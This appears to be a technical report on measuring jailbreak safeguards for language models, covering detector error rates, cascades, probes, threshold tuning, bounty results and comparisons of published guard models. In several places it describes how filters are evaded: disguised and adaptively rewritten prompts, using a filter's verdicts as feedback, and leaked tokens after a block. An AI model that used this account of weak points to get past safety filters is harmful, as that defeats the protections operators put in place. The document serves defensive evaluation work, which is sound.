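Before a repair goes live, it should pass a test on prompts that were not used to make it. Sandoval and Topcu accept an update only if the detection rate does not fall by more than a set tolerance and the rate of wrongful blocks does not rise by more than a set tolerance. If the update fails, their system collects more labels up to a fixed limit, after which it leaves the case for full retraining. In 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended with an acceptable repair within the label limit, and the other 21 needed full retraining.

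## Testing the complete safeguard

A safeguard often contains several detectors, and its error rates can differ greatly from those of any single detector. Users and attackers face the whole safeguard, so the operator has to measure its error rates as well as those of each detector.

### How the errors of two classifiers combine

Suppose two classifiers each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent. If either one can block a request, an attack gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. This raises the TPR to 99%, but it also raises the FPR to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the safeguard blocks a request only when both classifiers flag it, as in a simple cascade, the TPR falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the FPR falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

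Part of the gain from 90% to 99% comes from accepting more false alarms. If a classifier's benign and attack scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, lowering its threshold until the FPR reaches 2% would raise the TPR to 94% without a second classifier. A fair comparison gives every arrangement the same FPR, so here the operator has reset the thresholds so that each arrangement flags 1% of benign requests, again assuming normal scores and independent errors.

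| Arrangement | FPR of each classifier | TPR of each classifier | Combined TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Either can block | 0.5% | 85% | 97.7% |
| Both must agree | 10% | 99% | 98.0% |
| One threshold on the average score | not used | not used | 99.7% |

At the same false-positive rate, the two voting rules perform almost equally well. Averaging the classifiers' scores works better because it can catch an attack that both classifiers score fairly high but neither scores high enough to flag.

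Independence is the weak point in these figures. Classifiers that learned from the same examples tend to miss the same attacks, such as a kind of disguise that the training data lacked. With m for the miss rate of each classifier and ρ for the correlation between their misses:

chance that both miss = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

Replacing m with the FPR in the same formula gives the chance that both classifiers raise a false alarm. The next table uses the original thresholds, at which each classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

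| Correlation | Either can block: TPR, FPR | Both must agree: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0%, 1.99% | 81.0%, 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 97.2%, 1.79% | 82.8%, 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 94.5%, 1.50% | 85.5%, 0.51% |
| 1 | 90.0%, 1.00% | 90.0%, 1.00% |

A correlation of only 0.2 nearly triples the share of attacks that get past both classifiers, from 1% to 2.8%. It raises the cascade's low FPR even more, to about 21 times as high, because a harmless virology question that triggers one classifier will often trigger the other.

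A tester doesn't need to estimate ρ. It is enough to run the second classifier on the attacks that the first one missed. With c for the share of those that it catches:

combined TPR = TPR₁ + (1 − TPR₁) · c

Of the replayed red-team prompts described at the start of the report, 2% succeeded against the input classifier alone and 0.5% against both classifiers, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The estimate of c can be imprecise because a good first classifier leaves few misses to test. If the first classifier catches 950 of 1,000 attacks and the second catches 45 of the remaining 50, the exact interval for c is 78% to 97%.

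### Choosing the thresholds together

When either classifier can block, their false alarms add up, so an operator that gives each one the full false-positive budget may overspend it by a factor of two. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by tuning their input and output classifiers as a pair. They tried combinations of the two thresholds and measured the FPR of the full system for each. They discarded every combination that broke one of the limits listed in the section on benign examples. From the rest, they chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks:

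maximize TPR(τ_in, τ_out), subject to FPRₖ(τ_in, τ_out) ≤ αₖ for every benign set k

Here τ_in and τ_out are the two thresholds, and αₖ is the limit for benign set k.

A small example shows how much the search can improve detection. Suppose that, each at an FPR of 1%, the input classifier catches 90% of attacks and the output classifier 80%, with normal scores and independent errors as before. If the input classifier uses the whole 1% budget, the safeguard catches 90%. Giving the weaker classifier a tenth of the budget raises detection to about 95%, and an even split raises it to about 96%. The exact split matters little here, but leaving out the weaker classifier lowers detection by about six percentage points.

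This search needs attacks as well as benign requests, so the thresholds depend on which attacks were collected. Sharma and colleagues describe choosing the thresholds on their jailbreak dataset, which includes the 5,681 attempts with techniques withheld from training, and they don't mention excluding those attempts. Two thresholds can't overfit thousands of attempts by much. A more likely problem is that the chosen split suits these attacks but would be wrong for later ones, for instance if attackers switched from disguising their prompts to disguising the answers.

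### From single exchanges to whole conversations

False alarms add up over a conversation as they do over the long automated tasks in the earlier example. With an FPR of 0.05% per exchange and independent errors, the chance of at least one in 50 exchanges is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%

False alarms usually cluster, which lowers this figure but concentrates the harm. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern a sensitive subject and have an FPR of 5% per exchange, while the rest have an FPR of zero. The average is still 0.05%. Over 50 exchanges, the safeguard interrupts only 0.9% of all conversations, but it interrupts 92% of those on the sensitive subject.

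The chance of detecting an attack also grows with each harmful exchange. If an attacker needs five such exchanges and the safeguard has an independent 60% chance of catching each, it stops 99% of these attacks before they finish. The real figure will be lower, because a disguise that works on the first exchange will probably work on the next four. To measure the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, the tester should run whole conversations through the safeguard and calculate the share with at least one flag.

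The unit also matters when comparing published rates. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on conversations and found an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% of queries for a later system and describe it as much lower than 0.38%. A conversation with eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, has a 0.4% chance of at least one flag. If the two papers counted different units, that difference could explain much of the apparent improvement.

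### Which refusal rate belongs to which result

Summaries of Anthropic's 2025 work often cite two results that come from different systems at different operating points. Red teamers spent thousands of hours on one system without finding a universal jailbreak, and the other system barely increased the refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. None of the 113 reports described such a method. But the team had set the thresholds to favor robustness, and the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

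The later pair of classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, produced the increase of just 0.38 points on 5,000 production conversations. The evidence for that pair's robustness is the test described at the start of the report, in which the guarded model blocked 95% of software-generated attempts and the model alone blocked 14%. No red-teamer attacked this pair in the study.

| System | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Evidence on attacks |
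|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed prototype | about 44% | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved classifiers, same weapons topics | about 1.74% | Fewer successes than the prototype on replayed red-team prompts |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers | 0.38 points above the model alone | 95% of generated attempts blocked |
| Public demonstration, chemical weapons | not given | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |

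A detector can catch more attacks at an FPR of 44% than at 0.38%. If scores for attacks and harmless text followed normal curves of equal spread, a detector with a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 0.38% would miss only about one attack in 60,000 at an FPR of 44%. A real detector would miss more, because some attacks score as low as harmless text. But the difference is still large enough that resistance measured at 44% is weak evidence about the same design at 0.38%.

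The classifiers in the second row come closest to combining the two results. They cut refusals to about 1.74% and did better than the prototype on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. But the red-teamers wrote those prompts to beat the prototype, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be fully representative.

Anthropic ran the public demonstration in February 2025, with 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and eight questions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic didn't publish a refusal rate for the demonstration system, so outsiders can't place the result on an ROC curve. The result also doesn't prove that this system was weaker than the prototype, since one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of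 the demonstration and none in 4,720 hours of prototype testing could easily come from the same underlying rate.

The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000. Anthropic called it not statistically significant, which can happen when a test treats the two refusal rates as coming from separate samples. If the classifiers scored the same conversations and the same answers that the unguarded model gave, they could only add refusals. The 19 extra refusals would then give an exact 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.59 points, which excludes zero.

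Finally, when a system streams its answer, the user may see harmful text before the system blocks the rest. In a separate check on 10,000 attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the output classifier stopped, Sharma and colleagues took the text up to the flag, which the user would already have seen, and had a language model judge it. The model rated 117 of these fragments harmful, so 1.17% of attempts produced harmful text before the block, in addition to the 3.3% that drew no flag. Anyone testing a streaming safeguard should grade the text that reached the user.

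### What counts as a successful attack

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the prototype's main goal, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The detailed results partly address this objection. Nine of the 113 reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's. No report had more than five answers that matched the unrestricted model's detail, though the best red-teamer reached six by combining several reports.

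Anthropic's reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is that a novice would need reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step has to succeed. With an unrestricted model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the safeguard, they assume a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one, and a partial answer gives a 50% chance of success:

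success per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% without the safeguard and 0.77⁵⁰ = 0.0002% with it. (The paper puts the reduction at about five orders of magnitude.)

The result depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. If the attacker can tell when a step has failed and can try each step three times independently, the chance of finishing is 99% without the safeguard and 54% with it. The safeguard then reduces the chance by a factor of less than two, instead of tens of thousands. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could probably recover from some errors by asking again, and they present the model only as an illustration. The model supports reporting partial successes, because their importance depends on how easily an attacker can fill the gaps.

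A bypass can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science exam, with and without two kinds of disguise that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Counting the answers that passed the classifiers would therefore overstate how much help an attacker got. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

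### A cascade with a probe in front

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production is a cascade, but it doesn't simply require two votes. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model generates its answer. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It then makes the decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores:

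final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Over a month of shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The probe's threshold can be this loose only because it escalates requests instead of blocking them, so a false alarm at this stage adds just some computation and a short delay. The complete system added 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of input and output classifiers did.

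The larger classifier cannot catch what the probe misses, however, because it never receives what the probe clears. For an earlier cascade, whose first stage was a small language model, the team set the first threshold to escalate the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming. That cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the next stage. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's version as starting with a fast classifier that detects dangerous topics, such as biology, rather than jailbreak attempts.

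A probe is useful to combine with a separate language model because the two make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, the scores of the probe and the small classifier had a lower rank correlation than the scores of two language-model classifiers. Averaging the probe with the small classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging the two language models, as expected when errors are less correlated. The team chose each pair's weights on the same attacks it used for the final score, which slightly favors the averages, but equal weights did almost as well. The comparison is also incomplete for benign traffic, because all the detectors flagged 0.1% of WildChat but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

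### How far 21 vulnerabilities can rank four systems

Red-teamers attacked four generations of these safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. An exact Poisson interval, which works like the exact binomial interval described earlier, suits counts of these vulnerabilities.

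| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Exact 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

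All four intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the rates really differ, so a direct test is better. The probe cascade, the newest system, received 22% of the queries sent to it and the oldest system together. If both were equally vulnerable, it should account for about three of their 14 vulnerabilities, and it would account for one or none 15% of the time by chance. The data therefore aren't enough to show that the probe cascade is safer than the oldest system, even though its measured rate is less than a third as high.

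Combining the three newer systems gives slightly stronger evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the oldest system. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favor about 4.5% of the time, or about 9% counting gaps in both directions. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better than the old pair, but the data don't support ranking the three. The team would need roughly a million queries against each system to confirm a difference as large as the one between the oldest and newest.

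The true uncertainty is larger than these calculations show, because they treat queries as independent when one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

The tests also differed in ways that could change the rates. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the probe cascade guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes probably made each query more effective, but participants no longer spent credits on queries, which may have encouraged them to send more weak ones. The query count depends on the safeguard, because it includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A looser setting would exclude more users and so make the safeguard appear to have more vulnerabilities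 per query.

The time taken to find a vulnerability is no better for ranking the systems. The single vulnerability found in the probe cascade took a self-reported 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum among the four systems. But the minimum of thirteen times will usually be lower than a single time, even if both systems are equally hard to break. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, and one attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

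No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got the model behind the probe cascade to answer all eight questions with half the unrestricted model's detail. Cunningham and colleagues make a weaker claim about the two-stage cascade, that no single jailbreak got answers to all the questions in detail similar to the unrestricted model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The cascade's five vulnerabilities don't include these jailbreaks, so the count covers only what the program's participants could find.

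The last column of the table also shows that the same threshold can flag a different share of new traffic. The team set thresholds so that the oldest system, the exchange classifier, and the second stage of the two-stage cascade, running alone, each flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. The probe cascade refused more than the two-stage cascade, so any advantage it has in robustness may come partly from a stricter setting.

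### Google DeepMind's weighted error

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes without fixing either rate. Their detectors look for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. For each possible threshold, they calculated a weighted average of the error rates on several validation sets and took the threshold with the lowest result:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts brings more than ten extra points of detection. By the cost formula given earlier, these weights imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt when there are 100 attacks per million requests.

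A weighted error is convenient for ranking many detectors, but it doesn't limit the FPR. The probe the team selected for its main experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.2% of very long prompts full of harmless code, and 6.7% of short hard negatives. An operator who allows an FPR of at most 0.1% couldn't use the probe at that threshold to block requests, however low its weighted error.

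Rankings can also change with the weight given to misses. The published test errors fit a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error of Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted detector, would be about 3.1% instead of the reported 2.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall behind a probe variant that it narrowly beats in the published ranking.

To choose the cascade's two probe thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by assuming that the language model handles every prompt. They sort the prompts by probe score and calculate how much the error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring prompts or flagged the highest-scoring ones itself. At each step, they assign prompts to the probe from whichever end adds the least error per language-model call avoided. This produces a curve of error against the number of language-model calls, from which an operator can pick a point.

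Sending about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. The team also reports that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain, because most of the error bars overlap and the published curve comes from trying thresholds on the test data.

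### Why fixed attacks give an optimistic TPR

Kramár and colleagues tested the same detectors on plain requests for help with cyberattacks, on known jailbreak techniques, and on a set they call adaptive red teaming. For the last set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as a natural part of a longer text, and an automated judge checked that the rewritten prompt still drew a harmful answer.

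| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless code | Missed, plain attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Most sensitive probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

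A tester who used only known jailbreaks would report a TPR of nearly 98% for the selected probe and rank it well above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the adaptive set, the probe's miss rate is 18 times as high, and it falls far behind Flash. Only the most sensitive probe resists the adaptive attacks, and it flags 44% of long prompts that contain only harmless code. Like Anthropic's prototype, it achieves this resistance with an FPR too high for ordinary use.

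The results table has no row for the cascade. Any attack that scores below the probe's lower threshold passes without reaching the language model, so the cascade probably misses some of the attacks that the probe misses. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

Even this set is easier to defend against than a real attacker. Gemini wrote each of its 431 fixed prompts in one attempt. An earlier version that gave the attacking model repeated feedback did not work significantly better, but a highly motivated person can work for weeks and change methods. The paper cites research in which attackers who knew how a defense worked got past most of the defenses tested.

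Testing on fixed attacks gives optimistic results for two reasons. First, many of the attacks are already public, so the detector's developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Second, attackers don't use methods in the same proportions as a test set. In the earlier example of a detector that misses one family in twenty, the TPR falls from 95% to zero at the same threshold once attackers learn which family gets through and use only that one.

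### Red teaming at the deployed threshold

Red teaming measures how much effort it takes to find that weak family. It is informative only if the red-teamers face the same thresholds as ordinary users. If the operator relaxes the thresholds afterwards to reduce refusals, the red-team result no longer applies, as the difference between Anthropic's prototype and its later classifiers shows. A workable sequence is:

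1. Freeze every threshold, the guarded model and the code that connects them.
2. Measure the FPR of the complete system on benign conversations, with the model's own refusals counted separately.
3. Run the fixed attacks through the complete system, recording which detector stopped each one and what text reached the user.
4. Give red-teamers access to that frozen system and record their queries, hours, successes and partial successes.
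5. If any threshold changes, repeat the benign measurement and the fixed attacks, then run at least a short new round of red teaming.

Two conditions made the public demonstration easier to beat than a live service. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in ordinary operation it could investigate accounts that set off repeated flags and retrain the classifiers. Other conditions may have made the safeguard look stronger than it is. A bounty of a few tens of thousands of dollars may attract less skill and patience than a well-funded group would bring. Participants in the prototype test also had no reason to go beyond half the unrestricted model's detail, because Anthropic paid them at that point.

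The grading also needs checking. The prototype's most successful red-teamers got their scores mainly from the reworded questions and very long answers mentioned earlier. In the public demonstration, the grader, a language model, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

Attacking the complete system can also expose faults that the classifier's scores would not show. One report on the prototype first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, so they would all have counted as detections on an ROC curve, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

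## Comparing published detectors and reporting your own

A supplier that publishes one TPR and one FPR for a detector gives buyers a single point on the detector's ROC curve. One point from each of two detectors is sometimes enough to choose between them, provided both were measured on the same data with the same definition of an attack.

### What two operating points can settle

Lowering a threshold only adds flags, so a detector's TPR never falls as its FPR rises. This limits where the unpublished parts of its curve can lie. The BELLS-O benchmark by Waibl and colleagues has an example of each possible outcome. The TPRs below are averaged over its four jailbreak datasets, and the FPRs over the three that include benign requests in jailbreak form.

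| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.2 has a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate (FPR) than PIGuard. With a threshold strict enough to lower its FPR to 15.9%, PIGuard would catch at most 72.7% of attacks, so GPT-5.2 does better at every FPR from 15.9% to 58.5%. The figures don't show which detector would catch more attacks at an FPR below 15.9%, such as an operator's limit of 1%.

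Between gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither is better on both rates. The proper remedy is to raise the threshold of gpt-oss-120b until its FPR is also 14.4%, which requires its scores. A cruder method needs only the published pair. Ignoring a random share of a detector's flags lowers both rates in proportion:

new TPR = TPR · (target FPR / FPR) = 88.2% × 14.4/14.7 ≈ 86.4%

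That is still almost nine points above Sonnet's TPR, and a real threshold would usually do better, because it drops the least suspicious items first. At an FPR of 14.4%, gpt-oss-120b therefore wins, at least on the point estimates. (Each FPR is uncertain by about two points.)

The same calculation doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 is better. Randomly ignoring GPT-5.2's flags until its FPR falls to 12.5% would reduce its TPR to 71.1%, but using a real threshold instead could give any TPR up to 90.5%. GPT-5.4's TPR of 86.4% is within that range, so the comparison can't be settled until someone publishes scores.

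Averages can also hide cases where we can't tell which detector is better. On jailbreaks collected from the internet, PIGuard caught 91.8% and GPT-5.2 caught 84.2%. That dataset has no FPR, so PIGuard may be better there or may just flag more inputs.

### Specialised detectors against general models

Waibl and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract covers 28 systems from 17 providers, and their revised paper covers 33 systems. Both compare specialised guard models with prompted general language models on detection, false alarms, latency and cost.

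The rankings use one main setting for each system. The general models got the same short instruction, to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Guard models used their own input formats, and Lakera Guard, a commercial service, ran on its default policy. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has a middle category called "controversial", which the researchers counted as harmful.

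These choices affect the ranking. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version leads the test on direct harmful requests with a TPR of 94.9%. If "controversial" counted as safe, its TPR would fall to 82.3% and its rank to 17th of 24. The wording of the instruction matters as much. A longer instruction raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 93.9% to 86.1%. Using one instruction for every model is fair, but it doesn't show each model's best performance.

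| Task | System | Type | TPR | FPR | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Direct requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | free tier |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
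| Jailbreaks | GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| Prompt injections | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 | $0.14 |

(For jailbreaks and injections, latency and cost are averages over all six attack datasets. Times for models that the researchers ran themselves exclude network delay.)

On direct requests, the best systems of both types catch about the same share, and the specialised ones are about five times as fast. The conference abstract also described them as about ten times cheaper, but the revised paper drops this claim. Qwen3Guard costs $0.13 per 1,000 prompts when it processes them one at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b, but only $0.004 in large batches. The specialised model would therefore be much cheaper for a service with enough traffic to fill large batches, but might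 not be for one with little traffic.

The FPR of 0.0% comes from only 300 benign prompts, so by the rule of three, the true FPR could be as high as 1%. The five test runs don't lower that limit, because they all used the same 300 prompts.

General models do better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks, with a median FPR of 14.2% rather than 50.4% on benign requests in jailbreak form. Lakera Guard has the highest TPR, but flagging 81.9% of all prompts at random would also catch 81.9% of the attacks. Every system has an average FPR of at least 6.1% on these benign requests, which is far above any budget in this report, although such requests make up a small part of ordinary traffic.

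The result reverses again on prompt injection, where PIGuard has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the best general model, gpt-oss-120b. The general models' instruction was about harm and didn't mention injection, so a better instruction might narrow the gap.

Waibl and colleagues conclude that newer or larger models raise fewer false alarms but don't miss fewer attacks. The matched-point test supports only part of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Sonnet 4.5, with about the same TPR and an FPR of 14.4% instead of 25.6%. But in three of the six pairs they compare, including GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, both rates fell. Both rates would also fall if a model applied a stricter standard for answering "harmful" without getting better at telling attacks from benign requests.

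Reported rates also depend on how missing verdicts are counted. The leaderboard excludes any response without a verdict, and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gave verdicts on only 4,213 of the 5,507 harmful prompts in the researchers' own jailbreak set. Its reported TPR of 70.0% covers only those 4,213 prompts. Over all 5,507, the TPR is about 54% if the operator lets requests through when the detector gives no verdict. If the operator blocks them, the TPR is about 77%, but the FPR rises from about 6% to 13%.

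### Similar F1, opposite errors

Much of the literature still ranks detectors by F1, which is even less useful for choosing a detector than a single operating point. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final responses and reasoning traces, the text some models write before they answer. A trace can describe a harmful method even when the final response is a refusal.

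The researchers collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and had four reasoning models respond, two of them with their refusals removed. This gave 5,000 complete examples. Three other language models then labelled each part by majority vote, and people stepped in only when none of the three could support the majority label with an exact quotation.

The average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on responses and 66.3% on traces. These are the error rates of the models that the researchers single out as the most balanced at each stage:

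| Stage | Detector | F1 | Miss rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning traces | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.3% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Responses | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.1% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

An F1 of 91% thus goes with a false alarm on one safe prompt in eleven.

Lower in the ranking, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 have nearly the same F1 on responses, 63.4% and 62.9%. Wu and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 mainly flags safe content while Llama Guard 4 mainly misses unsafe content. To see how both can score alike, write F1 in terms of the two rates, with π for the share of unsafe items:

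F1 = 2π · TPR / (π · (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) · FPR)

In this test, 45% of the responses were unsafe. A hypothetical detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 60% would get an F1 of 0.63, and so would one with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 7%. The detector with the higher TPR might serve as the first stage of a cascade, but it would be unacceptable as a filter that blocks answers, because it would block 60% of the safe ones.

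A detector can even score well on F1 without doing anything useful. On a subset of encoded prompts and the text they produced, both sizes of Google's ShieldGemma have identical scores throughout, consistent with flagging every one of the roughly 270 items. On the reasoning traces in that subset, their F1 of 55.5% is the highest of all 18 models. Wu and colleagues' own results are therefore good evidence against their claim that F1 is a reliable indicator of correct judgment.

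### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

Buyers also want to know how many attacks a detector would stop that the model wouldn't already refuse. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten published attacks against seven models and six filters. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a benign request on the same topic, such as one for a history of bomb technology.

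Their main tables put the attack success rate on the model alone next to a "pass rate", the share of attacks for which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the response. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the filter's contribution, because the pass rate also counts attacks that the model refused. For example, one attack on Llama 2 succeeded 17% of the time without a filter and had a pass rate of 57% with OpenAI's moderation service, even though the filter didn't help the attacker.

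The filter's contribution has to be measured as the share of successful attacks that it flags. The researchers give the counts for this for four attacks on Mistral 7B, with the filter reading only the prompt. The last row gives the false alarms on the paired benign requests.

| Attack type | Success, no filter | With OpenAI moderation | With Llama Guard | With o3 as the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
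| Refined by a language model | 97% | 28% | 12% | 1% |
| Split into parts | 67% | 38% | 15% | 0% |
| Optimised against the model | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten inside a scenario | 85% | 53% | 10% | 2% |
| **Benign requests flagged** | | 5% | 6% | 14% |

On a model that refuses little, a filter thus stops most of these attacks. The paper's summary goes further and states that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique. That claim is weaker than it sounds because PromptGuard, one of the six filters, flagged every request, benign or harmful. The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, support the claim better, though o3 took about seven seconds per attack and flagged one in seven benign requests.

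Xin and colleagues also let one attack use the moderation service's verdicts as feedback. Its success rate against the filter rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter, while the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The researchers correctly take this as evidence that jailbreaking takes more effort with a filter, but one or two extra rounds were enough to cut the filter's benefit from 69 percentage points to 9. The result is described as preliminary and covers only one attack, one model and one filter, so it can't show how far other filters' benefits would fall.

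### Reading a supplier's model card

NVIDIA's model card *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* describes NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, a detector that NVIDIA calls ready for commercial use. The detector takes an embedding of the prompt (a list of 768 numbers that represents it) and classifies it with a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). NVIDIA reports an F1 of 0.9601, an FPR of 0.42% and a miss rate of 4.35% on the public dataset JailbreakHub.

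This detector's TPR of 95.65% and FPR below 0.5% can't be compared with the figures in the tables above because the data differ, although they look better than almost all of them. Solving the F1 formula for the share of attacks gives about 8.6 benign prompts for every jailbreak in the test set, and so a precision of about 96%. With 100 attacks per million requests, the same two rates would give a precision of 2.2%, or about 44 false alarms for every attack caught.

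The solution also explains how the miss rate can be 4.35% when NVIDIA states, under "Technical Limitations", that false positives and false negatives each occur on less than 1% of the evaluated examples. Jailbreaks make up only about a tenth of the examples, so missing 4.35% of them is an error on about 0.45% of the whole set. A buyer who reads only the statement about limitations would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of at least four.

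| What NVIDIA reports | What a buyer still can't know |
|---|---|
| The output is a yes-or-no label and a score | The threshold that separates yes from no, how NVIDIA chose it, and the rates at any other threshold |
| The input may come from either of two embedding models | Whether the published rates hold for both |
| The detector decides whether a prompt is a jailbreak | Whether it should flag a harmless request in jailbreak form, or a harmful one asked directly |
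| Three public datasets with 8,213 prompts, plus generated jailbreaks | How many jailbreaks NVIDIA generated, of what kinds, and how many prompts remained after it removed duplicates |
| A fifth of the combined data served as a test set | The results on it |
| Results on JailbreakHub | The number of prompts, any overlap with the training data, and the TPR for each attack family |
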